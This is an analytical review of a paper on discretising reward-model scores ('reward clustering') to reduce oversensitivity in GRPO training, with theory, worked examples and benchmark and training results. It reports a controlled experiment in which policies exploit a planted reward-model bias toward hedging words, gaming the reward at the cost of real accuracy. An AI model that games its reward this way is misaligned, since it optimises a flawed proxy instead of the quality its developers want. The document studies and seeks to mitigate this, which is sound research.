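$$D_{\text{raw}}(\epsilon)=\Phi\left(\frac{\rho(1-\epsilon)}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad S_{\text{raw}}(\epsilon)=2\,\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\rho}{\sqrt2}\right)-1$$

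With a threshold at the midpoint, each answer falls on the correct side with probability $\Phi(\rho/2)$. A good answer earns a higher reward than a bad one only if both fall on the correct side. Two answers of the same class get the same reward if both are on the correct side or both are on the wrong side. So at any tolerance below 1,

$$D_{\text{disc}}=\Phi(\rho/2)^2,\qquad S_{\text{disc}}=1-2\,\Phi(\rho/2)\,\Phi(-\rho/2)$$

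Discriminative ability is highest when the threshold is at the midpoint. A threshold $z$ standard deviations above the average bad answer gives $D=\Phi(z)\,\Phi(\rho-z)$. As $z$ increases, the first factor rises and the second falls, and their product is largest when they are equal, at $z=\rho/2$.

Viswanathan and colleagues leave these expressions as formulas. The figures below come from substituting two values of $\rho$ and setting the tolerance to zero. The first three percentage columns cover pairs with one good and one bad answer.

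| | Good answer ahead | Tied | Bad answer ahead | Equal pairs given equal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 2, raw scores | 92.1% | 0% | 7.9% | 0% |
| ρ = 2, midpoint threshold | 70.8% | 26.7% | 2.5% | 73.3% |
| ρ = 4, raw scores | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| ρ = 4, midpoint threshold | 95.5% | 4.4% | 0.05% | 95.6% |

At $\rho=2$ the threshold removes about two-thirds of the reversals, but it also changes more than a fifth of all good-against-bad comparisons from correct to tied. At $\rho=4$ the classes hardly overlap. The threshold lowers discriminative ability by about four points and treats nearly all equal pairs as equal.

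One theorem says that the threshold has higher specificity than raw scores at every signal-to-noise ratio, provided that the tolerance is no more than $1/\sqrt2$, or about 71% of the class gap. The proof is short. The difference between the two specificities is

$$S_{\text{disc}}-S_{\text{raw}}(\epsilon)=2\left[\Phi\left(-\frac{\epsilon\rho}{\sqrt2}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)\Phi\left(-\frac{\rho}{2}\right)\right]$$

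When $\epsilon$ is at most $1/\sqrt2$, the first term in the brackets is at least $\Phi(-\rho/2)$. The second term is always smaller than that, because it is $\Phi(-\rho/2)$ multiplied by a number below 1.

With a wider tolerance, raw scores can exceed the threshold's specificity, but their discriminative ability falls. At $\rho=2$, they match the threshold's specificity of 73.3% when the tolerance is about 78% of the class gap. Their discriminative ability is then 61.9%, compared with 70.8% for the threshold.

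A second theorem covers the whole exchange. It states that the average of the two measures is higher for the threshold than for raw scores at every $\rho$ and every tolerance below 1. To prove it, Viswanathan and colleagues first find the tolerance that suits the raw scores best:

$$\epsilon^*=\min\left(\frac12+\frac{2\log 2}{\rho^2},\ 1\right)$$

The proof then shows that the threshold still does better there. For large $\rho$ it uses standard bounds on the tails of the normal distribution. Those bounds are too loose for values from about 1.7 to 4.2, so the proof divides that range into seven intervals and computes a positive lower bound for each.

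The threshold's lead over the raw scores is modest when the raw scores use their best tolerance. The threshold averages 72.0% and the raw scores 67.7% at $\rho=2$, compared with 95.5% and 89.1% at $\rho=4$. The lead falls to 1.2 points at $\rho$ of about 1.2. It also shrinks towards zero when $\rho$ is very large, because raw scores with almost no error need no correction.

### What the average hides

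Averaging the two measures treats a lost distinction and a false distinction as equally bad, and nothing in the theory justifies that weighting. A reward that gives every answer the same score has a discriminative ability of zero and a specificity of 100%, so its average is 50%. At zero tolerance, a continuous reward has a specificity of zero, so its average can't exceed 50% however well it ranks answers. The constant reward therefore does at least as well as any continuous reward model, even though it gives the policy nothing to learn from. The theorem is more informative at the wider tolerances, where raw scores do better than the constant reward.

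Accuracy provides more natural weights, the proportions of equal and unequal pairs. At $\rho=2$ and zero tolerance, the threshold is more accurate than the raw scores if more than about 23% of the pairs are equal. This condition always holds when utility has only two values, because at least half of all pairs are then equal (exactly half if a prompt has equal numbers of good and bad answers, and more otherwise). The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption of binary utility. If an essay could deserve any of ten equally common grades, only one pair in ten would be equal.

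Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that real utility often has more than two classes. They expect their derivations to carry over but haven't shown that they do. With bounded error the extension is easy, because a threshold at the midpoint of each gap still separates all the classes. With normal error, extra classes cause more mistakes. With three classes at $\rho=2$ and a threshold in each gap, an answer in the middle class can leave its range in either direction, so two middle-class answers get the same reward only 52% of the time, against 73% for two answers from the same class in a two-class problem. If there are three classes but only one threshold, two of the classes are on the same side of it and the reward loses most of the difference between them.

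Viswanathan and colleagues also don't expect equal error variance to hold in practice, but this assumption seems less important. Suppose the class gap is 2, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1 for bad answers and 0.5 for good ones. The best threshold moves from the midpoint, 1.0 above the average bad answer, to about 1.2 above it, closer to the good answers. This improves discriminative ability only from 82.2% to 83.6%.

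A more practical difficulty is that the midpoint depends on the average scores of good and bad answers. Someone who could sort the answers into good and bad to compute those averages wouldn't need the reward model. The theorems prove that good thresholds exist but give no way to find one from the scores alone. At $\rho=2$, a threshold misplaced by half the class gap, so that it falls at the centre of the good class, has a discriminative ability of 48.9%. If the equal pairs are half good and half bad, its average is 60.8%, well below the 67.7% that raw scores reach with their best tolerance.

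Both measures also count pairs without regard to the size of the score difference. Raw scores put a small gap between most equally good answers. A threshold leaves most of them tied, but it puts a full point between the pairs that it splits. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so what matters in an update is how large the differences between classes are compared with those within them. For a two-level reward with a midpoint threshold, the signal-to-noise ratio is

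$$\rho_{\text{disc}}=\frac{2\,\Phi(\rho/2)-1}{\sqrt{\Phi(\rho/2)\,\Phi(-\rho/2)}}$$

The ratio is the difference between the average rewards of the two classes divided by the standard deviation within each class. The threshold raises a raw ratio of 4 to 6.4 but lowers a raw ratio of 2 to about 1.9, and the break-even point is close to 2.4. By this measure, a threshold helps a reward model that already separates the classes fairly well and slightly harms one that doesn't, whereas under the theorem about the average, the threshold does better at every signal-to-noise ratio.

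### From pairs to policies

The theorems cover a reward model's behaviour on pairs of answers, but not the policy that training produces. Based on experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that oversensitivity may be one reason why training with some reward models produces poor policies.

Judged by pair counts alone, raw scores are better than the threshold. In GRPO, a correct comparison pushes the policy in a useful direction, a reversed one pushes it in a harmful direction, and a tie does neither. At $\rho=2$, correct pairs outnumber reversed ones by 84.3 points in every hundred with raw scores and by 68.3 with the threshold. At $\rho=4$, the leads are 99.5 and 95.4 points. The lead is $2\Phi(\rho/\sqrt2)-1$ for raw scores and $2\Phi(\rho/2)-1$ for the threshold, so the threshold is behind at every signal-to-noise ratio. If errors were random and cancelled out during training, discretising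 would mostly throw away useful signal. The case for discretising therefore depends on the policy being able to learn the error.

The exact solution of KL-penalised training sharpens the point. Suppose the reference policy gives good answers with probability $p$, and the errors have the same normal distribution in both classes. The solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Averaged over the answers in a class, the error contributes the same factor to the good class and to the bad class, so it cancels from their ratio:

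$$\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{s/\beta}$$

The error doesn't affect the share of good answers, which approaches 100% as $\beta$ goes to 0. With a threshold, the share instead approaches the proportion of good answers among those above the threshold. If half the reference policy's answers are good and the threshold is at the midpoint, that proportion is 84.1% at $\rho=2$ and 97.7% at $\rho=4$. These results fit Gao and colleagues' expectation that noise of this kind would never make true quality fall.

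Under the theory's own model, then, the ideal policy for raw scores gives more good answers than the ideal policy for a discretised reward. Answers in the same utility class are also equally good by definition, so a policy that always picks one of them loses variety but no utility. Oversensitivity lowers quality only if learning from the false differences also makes the policy's other answers worse.

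The raw scores' advantage comes with a much larger shift away from the reference policy. Within each class, the solution moves the policy towards answers with large positive errors, which adds $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ to the KL divergence. With $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, that is 200. In the example, the threshold limits the divergence to 0.69, since half the reference answers score above the midpoint. Nearly all of the raw-score policy's divergence comes from favouring answers with large positive errors, which doesn't improve utility.

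A divergence of 200 is also far outside the range where the calculation is realistic. The typical answer under this policy would have an error 20 standard deviations above the average. No real collection of answers contains such an error, and there is no reason to expect a neural network's errors to follow a normal curve that far out. If extreme errors are more common than the normal curve predicts, the highest scores may be poor evidence of quality. The favourable result for raw scores depends on assuming normal errors in the far tail, where that assumption is least believable.

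The theorems have a similar weakness, because they assume a fixed distribution of errors while training keeps changing it. The errors may average zero over the reference policy's answers, but a policy that learns a style the reward model overscores will produce answers whose errors are mostly positive. Suppose $\rho=4$ and the new style adds one standard deviation to every score. The order of the raw scores doesn't change, so their discriminative ability stays at 99.8%. But if the threshold stays fixed, the share of bad answers above it rises from 2.3% to 15.9%, and the discriminative ability of the thresholded scores falls from 95.5% to 84.0%. The threshold therefore has to be adjusted during training as the policy's scores shift.

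## How are the classes found without labels?

Nobody knows the average scores of good and bad answers during training, so Viswanathan and colleagues place the class boundaries using only the scores in the current batch of responses. Their method, reward clustering, uses an existing reward model without retraining it and needs no labels for the new responses. It doesn't fix the number of classes in advance. Adding a constant to every score in the batch leaves the classes unchanged, so the boundaries rise with the policy's scores during training.

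### The algorithm

Reward clustering has four steps:

1. Score each response several times with dropout switched on, which disables a small random part of the reward model on each pass. The spread of these scores is an estimate of how uncertain the response's score is.
2. For every pair of responses, calculate the probability that their scores lie within a chosen distance $\Delta$ of each other.
3. Group the responses so that every pair within a group has a probability above a chosen minimum, $p^*$.
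4. Rank the groups by average score and give each response its group's rank as its reward.

If $T$ passes give response $i$ the scores $r_i^{(1)},\dots,r_i^{(T)}$, and $\hat\mu_i$ is the estimate of its mean score, the estimated standard deviation is

$$\hat\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_i^{(t)}-\hat\mu_i\right)^2}$$

The second step treats each score as an independent normal variable with this mean and standard deviation. The difference between two scores is then also normal, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. Let $g$ be the gap between the two means and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the difference (the square root of the summed variances). With $\Phi$ again standing for the cumulative normal distribution,

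$$P(|r_i-r_j|<\Delta)=\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta-g}{\tau}\right)-\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta+g}{\tau}\right)$$

When the standard deviations are tiny, this probability is close to 1 for scores less than $\Delta$ apart and close to 0 for scores further apart.

These probabilities alone don't define classes, because closeness, unlike equal quality, isn't transitive. A may be close to B, and B to C, while A and C are far apart. The third step therefore uses complete-linkage clustering, which starts with each response in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. At each step, the algorithm finds the lowest pairwise probability within each possible merged group and chooses the merger where this value is highest. It keeps only mergers in which every pair stays above $p^*$, so a long chain of small differences can't put very different scores in one class.

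### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a neural network's units at each step, which discourages the network from depending on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network several times, with different units switched off each time. The more the outputs vary, the less certain the network's answer.

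Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave a theoretical basis for reading the variation this way. They showed that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that keeps a probability distribution over possible functions. Each random pass is then roughly a draw from that distribution, and the spread of the outputs reflects how uncertain the answer remains given the training data. Their proof, in the appendix, covers networks of any depth with dropout before every layer of weights.

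The argument applies to networks trained with dropout, but developers usually train reward models without it. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the spread is then not an exact estimate of uncertainty, but say they find it useful in practice. In a network trained without dropout, the spread shows how sensitive a score is to randomly switching off units. A sensitive score may also be unreliable, but the theory no longer guarantees this.

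Even an exact estimate would miss some of the most important errors. Dropout measures how much the scores vary when the same response is scored repeatedly, but the theory of coarse and noisy rewards concerns how much scores vary among different responses of equal quality. If a reward model has learned to underrate men's doubles champions, most dropout passes will repeat the mistake, and the low score will look reliable. Only $\Delta$ can provide tolerance for that kind of error.

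### Settings and cost

Viswanathan and colleagues use a dropout probability of 0.02 and four passes in all their experiments. The other two settings depend on the reward model. Besides Skywork V1 and its successor V2, they tested GRM, whose developers regularised its internal representations to help it generalise, and ArmoRM, which combines scores for several objectives.

| Reward model | Δ | p* |
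|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 and V2 | 10 | 0.8 |
| GRM | 5 | 0.6 |
| ArmoRM | 0.08 | 0.8 |

They chose these values on 13 handwritten prompts, for which they had labelled the classes of equally good responses. So the method does need a few labels for each new reward model, though none for the prompts used in training.

Thirteen prompts is a small sample for choosing $\Delta$, which then applies to every prompt, from naming a tennis champion to solving a maths problem. In the theory, the score gap between classes can differ from prompt to prompt, so a single $\Delta$ will merge real classes where the gap is small and split classes where the scores are widely spread.

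ArmoRM's scores for the Wimbledon question show the first problem. They run from 0.031 (Martina Hingis, a wrong answer) to 0.084 (Novak Djokovic), a range of 0.053, which is less than ArmoRM's $\Delta$ of 0.08. Unless the scores had standard deviations of about 0.023 or more, all eight answers would fall into one class and earn the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. The loss would be limited, because ArmoRM scores two of the six champions below Jack Sock, who didn't win. But it scores the other four above both wrong answers, and that information would be lost.

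The compute needed to calculate rewards grows in proportion to the number of passes, but calculating rewards is only part of the work in reinforcement learning. Over six runs on machines with eight H100 processors, average throughput fell from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute, so training takes about 15% longer.

Four passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If repeated scores are normally distributed with a true standard deviation of 2, the estimate will fall between about 0.5 and 3.5 in 95% of cases.

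### A worked example

This example uses seven of the answers to the Wimbledon question, with their Skywork V1 scores and the settings for that model, $\Delta=10$ and $p^*=0.8$. If we assume that every score has a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.83, and two responses can share a class only if their scores are less than about 7.6 apart.

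The algorithm first joins Djokovic (−1.3) with Barbora Strýcová (−1.7), a women's doubles champion, and Sock (−18.8) with Robert Farah (−19.3). Hingis (−21.9) joins Sock and Farah next. Juan Sebastián Cabal (−15.4) follows, because the two players furthest apart in the enlarged group, Cabal and Hingis, have an 89% chance of lying within 10 points of each other. Hsieh Su-wei (−8.2) then joins Djokovic and Strýcová, where the corresponding probability is 86%. Merging the two remaining groups would put Djokovic and Hingis together, and their chance of lying within 10 points of each other is close to zero, so the algorithm stops at two classes.

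Hsieh and Cabal end up in different classes even though the probability for this pair, 84%, is above the minimum. If one close pair were enough to merge two groups, all seven answers would form a single class, because no two neighbouring scores are more than 7.2 points apart.

The upper class contains three correct answers. The lower class mixes two correct answers, Cabal and Farah, with two wrong ones. With the upper class worth 1 and the lower class worth 0, GRPO would compute these advantages:

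| Answer | Correct? | Score | Reward | Advantage from raw scores | Advantage from classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.15 |
| Strýcová | yes | −1.7 | 1 | 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Hsieh | yes | −8.2 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.15 |
| Cabal | yes | −15.4 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.87 |
| Sock | no | −18.8 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.87 |
| Farah | yes | −19.3 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Hingis | no | −21.9 | 0 | −1.20 | −0.87 |

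Clustering helps Hsieh, whose answer now gets the same reward as Djokovic's. However, the update now discourages Cabal's correct answer more than twice as strongly as before, and it penalises Hingis less. Of the ten pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the raw scores order nine correctly, while the classes order six correctly and tie the other four. The benefit is that 5 of the 11 pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong now tie exactly.

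A threshold at −17, in the 3.4-point gap between Cabal and Sock, would classify Cabal correctly, but without labels there is no basis for choosing it. The widest gap between neighbouring scores is between Hsieh and Cabal.

In this example, any common standard deviation below about 2.6, including zero, gives the same two classes. At 3, the seven answers form four classes, with Hsieh and Cabal each alone. Greater uncertainty therefore splits the scores more finely, even though a noisy difference between two scores is a weak reason to reward them differently. This happens because the rule merges two responses only when their scores are close with high enough probability, and noise lowers that probability. With $p^*$ above one half, more uncertainty can never help a pair qualify. If the standard deviations exceeded about 5.5, even two responses with identical scores would not be merged.

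A rule that separated responses only when there was high confidence that they differed would merge more responses as noise increased. Under the current rule, $\Delta$ accounts for nearly all the merging, and the dropout estimate reduces it.

### Ranks and batches

Because the rewards are ranks, they don't record how far apart the classes are. This makes no difference with two classes, because GRPO's advantages are the same whatever the gap, but it matters with three or more. Suppose three responses score 30, 15 and −60 and each forms its own class. The raw scores give advantages of about 0.89, 0.51 and −1.40, so the update reinforces the second response along with the first. The ranks 2, 1 and 0 give 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the second response gets no reinforcement. If it was nearly as good as the first and the third was nonsense, ranking has discarded useful information. But ranking also means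 that a bad answer with an absurdly high score earns only one point more than the class below it.

A response's reward also depends on the other responses in the batch. In the worked example, if Hsieh and Cabal were the only two answers, they would tie. If the policy also sampled Djokovic, Hsieh would join Djokovic's class and Cabal would drop to the class below. A third answer can therefore determine whether two others get different rewards. With raw scores, it can change both of their advantages but not the difference between their scores.

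This makes the boundary less exact than a fixed threshold. A response near the edge of a class will land in the higher class in some batches and the lower class in others, and the random dropout passes can add to the variation. A slightly higher score can still improve the response's chances of a higher reward, so some incentive to hedge remains.

### The test on tied answers

Viswanathan and colleagues first tested clustering without training any policies, on a benchmark that includes equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains for evaluating reward models. In most domains, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones. The Ties domain instead contains 102 prompts that the researchers created by hand with some help from AI models. One is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers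 and any number of wrong ones.

The standard score for Ties combines two tests that a reward model passes or fails on each prompt. Accuracy requires every right answer to score higher than every wrong one. Margin requires the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one to be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. Accuracy makes up 60% of the overall score and margin 40%. Malik and colleagues included the margin so that, in reinforcement learning, the push towards correct answers would be stronger than the push towards one correct answer over another.

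A reward model can pass the margin test and still be considerably oversensitive. It could score the seven colours anywhere from 5 to 9, provided that every wrong answer scored below 1. GRPO would turn those differences into advantages whenever a group contained only right answers. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore also apply their own pairwise measures, discriminative ability and specificity, with a tolerance of a tenth of the spread of scores for each prompt. They treat all the right answers to a prompt as equally good and all the wrong ones as equally bad. The second assumption is weaker, because a reward model loses specificity if it scores a near miss above complete nonsense, a distinction that many people would endorse.

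They compared five treatments of the scores: leaving them raw, clipping the 20% of scores in the tails, averaging four dropout passes (which they call an ensemble), splitting each prompt's scores at the median, and clustering. The table gives the results for raw and clustered scores as percentages.

| Reward model | Scores | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average of the two | Standard accuracy | Standard overall score |
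|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | raw | 99.2 | 42.4 | 70.8 | 99.0 | 80.2 |
| | clustered | 97.4 | 52.5 | 74.9 | 74.5 | 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | raw | 98.1 | 45.2 | 71.7 | 88.2 | 71.4 |
| | clustered | 96.0 | 50.4 | 73.2 | 67.7 | 56.7 |
| GRM | raw | 97.0 | 41.4 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 67.7 |
| | clustered | 82.6 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 35.3 | 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | raw | 93.3 | 35.4 | 64.4 | 68.6 | 49.4 |
| | clustered | 85.4 | 56.0 | 70.7 | 36.3 | 43.7 |

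All four reward models separate right from wrong answers well, but their raw scores have the weakness that the theory describes, differing noticeably for most pairs of equally good answers. Clustering raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability for every model. GRM changes most, gaining 37 points of specificity and losing 14 points of discriminative ability. Skywork V1 has the best trade-off, gaining 10 points of specificity and losing less than 2 points of discriminative ability. For Skywork V2, the average rises by only 1.5 points, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.9 on the two figures, so that improvement is uncertain.

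If the average is weighted by the proportions of equal and unequal pairs, clustering does better for Skywork V1 when more than about 15% of pairs are equal, and for the other three when more than about 28% are. A benchmark made of ties will usually meet that condition. The responses that a policy samples in training may or may not meet it, depending on the prompts.

On the standard measures, clustering does much worse than the raw scores, with accuracy falling by 20 to 48 points and the overall score falling for all four models. Accuracy falls partly because a prompt fails if even one wrong answer ties with or outscores a right one. A prompt with seven right answers and three wrong ones has 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so a single tie lowers its discriminative ability by only about 5% but fails the whole prompt on accuracy. Clustering does still introduce errors. Skywork V1's raw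 scores rank every right answer above every wrong one on 99% of the prompts. After clustering, at least one wrong answer scores as high as some right answer, or higher, on about a quarter of the prompts. For GRM, this happens on nearly two-thirds of them.

Viswanathan and colleagues also report that clustering improves the margin for every reward model except Skywork V2, but these figures are hard to interpret. Their margin test requires the lowest-scoring right answer to beat the highest-scoring wrong one by a positive amount, so a reward model that passes it must also pass the accuracy test. Yet clustered GRM scores 59.8% on margin and 35.3% on accuracy, and Skywork V1 with a median split scores 86.3% on margin and 2.9% on accuracy. These scores would make sense if the calculation counted ties as passes, so that a prompt whose answers all received the same reward would pass. Under the stated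 definition, clustered GRM could score at most 35.3% on margin, below the 44.1% it scores without clustering.

None of the other treatments improved the average of the two proposed measures by more than a percentage point. Splitting at the median gave the lowest average for every reward model, between 62% and 64%. It raised specificity to about 60% but cut discriminative ability to about 67%, because the median puts half the responses on each side regardless of how many are right. A coarse reward with badly placed boundaries therefore did worse on this test than no discretisation.

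Averaging dropout passes barely changed the results for the two Skywork models and ArmoRM, but it lowered GRM's average from 69.2% to 63.3% and its standard accuracy from 83.3% to 71.6%. Randomly disabling 2% of the network therefore changed GRM's scores enough to reorder answers, even after averaging four passes. This is a reason to doubt that dropout cleanly measures uncertainty in a network trained without it.

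The comparison also does not test clustering the raw scores with the same $\Delta$ and a standard deviation of zero, which would show what dropout contributes. If this clustering did equally well, the extra passes and longer training time would be unnecessary.

### Varying the number of passes

In an appendix, Viswanathan and colleagues come closer to testing dropout's contribution by repeating the clustering of Skywork V1's scores with 3, 4, 8 and 12 passes. The average of discriminative ability and specificity stayed between 70.7% and 70.9%, and they report the same pattern for the other reward models. They call the result surprising because more passes should give a better estimate of the variance. A likely explanation is that the standard deviations are small compared with $\Delta$. In the worked example, all values from 0 to 2.6 produced identical classes, so a more precise estimate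 within that range would not change the classes.

However, this experiment conflicts with the main results, and the paper does not explain why. With four passes, which the appendix marks as the default, clustered Skywork V1 averages 70.9%. The main results give 74.9% for what should be the same configuration, and 70.8% for the raw scores. Specificity is lower in the appendix than in the main results (43.6% against 52.5%), while standard accuracy is higher (88.2% against 74.5%). The reported standard deviations, 0.8 points on each average, are too small to explain the 4-point difference.

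The appendix may have used different values of $\Delta$ or $p^*$ that merged fewer responses, but Viswanathan and colleagues don't say so. If it did, the experiment tested the number of passes in a setting where clustering barely changed the scores, and it provides little evidence about the setting used elsewhere. If the appendix figures are the correct ones, clustering gave Skywork V1 almost no benefit on this test. The much larger gain for GRM doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

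### From the benchmark to training

Better results on Ties may not lead to better policies. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven sets of tasks, including maths, coding and general knowledge. The models' overall RewardBench 2 scores predicted the quality of their choices well, with a correlation of 0.87, but their Ties scores predicted it less well. Malik and colleagues suggest that none of the tasks tested the skill that Ties measures. Oversensitivity also does no harm when a model only has to pick one response, because any of several equally good answers will do. Reinforcement learning uses every score in the group, so a false difference between equally good answers is more likely to affect training.

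They also trained policies with PPO, using 17 reward models. Nine of these were built from the same model family as the policy and had seen similar prompts in training. Their overall benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all performed about equally well, averaging between 59.5 and 60.7 on nine tasks. Reward models can therefore differ by several points on a benchmark with little effect on the trained policy's performance.

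## Does training on discretised rewards give better policies?

Viswanathan and colleagues tested reward clustering in two training experiments. In one, they built reward models with a known flaw and checked whether policies exploited it. In the other, they trained policies on the four public reward models they tested on Ties. They trained all the policies with GRPO, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta.

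### A planted taste for hedging

The controlled experiment combines a useful goal with a useless one. The useful goal is to follow precise instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. The useless goal is to sound non-committal by using hedging words ("possibly", "maybe") and avoiding intensifiers ("very", "absolutely").

Viswanathan and colleagues sampled responses from the Llama model and sorted them into four groups:

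| | Confident language | Hedged language |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | A | C |
| Fails the task | B | D |

They then built two kinds of preference pair. In primary pairs, the responses share a tone but differ in correctness, so A beats B and C beats D. In secondary pairs, the responses are equally correct but differ in tone, and the hedged one always wins, so C beats A and D beats B. One dataset had 90% primary pairs and 10% secondary pairs, and another had 80% and 20%. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on each dataset.

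These percentages don't determine how many points hedging is worth, because the hedged response wins every secondary pair and the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening its lead, however few such pairs there are. A larger share of secondary pairs means more of the training goes into widening that lead. The data also include no pairs of a confident correct answer (A) with a hedged wrong one (D). This is the only comparison where the two goals conflict, so the data gave the reward models no direct evidence about which goal matters more.

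Whether clustering can help depends on the size of the bonus for hedging relative to the bonus for solving the task. Suppose that solving the task adds 10 points to a score and hedging adds 2. The four groups then score 12 (C), 10 (A), 2 (D) and 0 (B). Clustering joins C with A and D with B, so hedging adds no reward. Now suppose that hedging adds 6 points, which gives scores of 16, 10, 6 and 0. The closest pair is now A and D, a correct answer and a wrong one. If the distance $\Delta$ is 8 and the scores are nearly certain, clustering puts those two in one class, with C above and B below. The rewards are 2 for C, 1 for A and D, and 0 for B, so hedging is worth as much as solving the task, whereas the raw scores favoured solving the task by 10 points to 6.

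### What the policies learned

Policies trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then worse as training continued. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall, but they measured true quality with another reward model, whereas here a program checks the answers. With 20% secondary pairs, the policies learned to hedge heavily and became less accurate. With 10%, Viswanathan and colleagues saw no overt overoptimisation, but accuracy still declined.

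Clustering reduced the use of hedging words and preserved accuracy on the task. Some incentive to hedge remained, and Viswanathan and colleagues describe the result as a modest optimisation of the secondary goal. They also tried clipping extreme scores, which worked well when 10% of the pairs were secondary, but they called it "disastrous" at 20%. All these results are averages over three runs.

They illustrate the difference with a riddle from IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions. The riddle describes something that is easy to get into but hard to get out of. After 32 training steps, the policy trained on raw scores answered that it was most likely a casino, but "possibly a nightclub or a bar". By step 112, it was inserting "possibly" where the word made little sense, as in "It can be hard to get out of possibly due to".

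The policy trained on clustered rewards also answered "casino" at step 32, and added that the riddle "may be a mystery to some". By step 64 it gave a plain answer and explained that a casino is hard to leave because of the potential for financial loss. Its answer at step 112 was identical, and still contained "may" and "likely", so the policy had picked up some hedging. Viswanathan and colleagues chose this single prompt as an illustration, so it gives little evidence of how often the raw-reward policy wrote so badly.

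The fall in accuracy shows that learning the false preference also damaged the useful skill, a link that the theory lacks. A fixed bonus for hedging wouldn't necessarily do this, since the policy could hedge and still answer correctly, earning both bonuses. Accuracy probably fell because the reward model kept raising the score as hedging words accumulated, well beyond the number in its training data. Answers stuffed with "possibly" would then score highly even when they broke the instructions.

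Clustering may have prevented this by removing the reward for the first small steps. A policy that rarely hedges learns to write answers with ten hedging words gradually, as answers with one or two extra hedging words earn slightly more than similar answers without them. If those answers all fall in the same class, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the extra hedging. This would explain how clustering could help even though it can't correct a very large error in the score of an extreme answer.

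The experiment shows that a policy can learn a false preference at the expense of real quality, and that clustering can limit the damage. But the test suits the method, because correctness has only two levels, as in the theory, and the researchers chose the one spurious habit in advance. A public reward model may have many smaller biases, some of which overlap with real differences in quality.

### Training on public reward models

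For a more realistic test, Viswanathan and colleagues used Skywork V1, Skywork V2, GRM and ArmoRM with the same clustering settings as on Ties. They combined 30,000 prompts on maths and instruction-following with 30,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A program could have checked the answers to the maths and instruction-following prompts, but the policies were trained only on the reward models' scores.

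GRPO sampled eight responses to each prompt. For each reward model, Viswanathan and colleagues trained policies on raw and clustered rewards, with a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.01 or 0.05, and used three random seeds for each combination. They did 48 training runs in total. They tested the policies on IFEval, GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and MATH (competition problems). Before training, the Llama model scored 77.5% on IFEval, 77.3% on GSM8K and 47.2% on MATH.

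The MATH results matter most for judging the method's reliability, because both failures that Viswanathan and colleagues report for discretised rewards occurred on MATH. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over three runs, with the standard deviation. The last column gives differences in percentage points.

| Reward model | β | Raw reward | Discretised reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
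| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | +1.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | −2.3 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | +6.4 |
| ArmoRM | 0.01 | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | +18.9 |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 | +0.7 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 | −18.2 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 | +0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 0.05 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 | +24.3 |

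Discretising raised the average in six of the eight rows, and both exceptions are for Skywork V2. If discretising had no effect, six or more of eight independent comparisons would still favour it about 14% of the time, so the count by itself is weak evidence. The sizes of the differences are more informative, and they vary widely between reward models.

The overall gain from discretising rewards comes from ArmoRM. Averaged over all eight rows, the score is 41.2% with raw rewards and 45.2% with discretised ones. Without ArmoRM, raw rewards do better, at 48.3% against 46.4%, but only because of a single failed run with Skywork V2.

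### Ten improvements and no regressions

Of the 24 comparisons between raw and discretised rewards across the three benchmarks, Viswanathan and colleagues count 10 as significant improvements, 14 as maintained performance and none as regressions. In a note on Hugging Face, they write that for every reward model they tried, discretising "either maintains or improves" how well the model trains a policy.

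The paper defines a significant difference in two ways. Under the first definition, the difference must be greater than one standard deviation. Under the second, the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages must not overlap. The definitions give different results for Skywork V2 at $\beta=0.01$, where the score fell by 2.3 points. This is more than either standard deviation (1.6 and 1.5), so it is a significant regression under the first definition. It is not significant under the second, because the two ranges overlap between 48.5 and 49.3. The claim of no regressions therefore holds only under the second definition.

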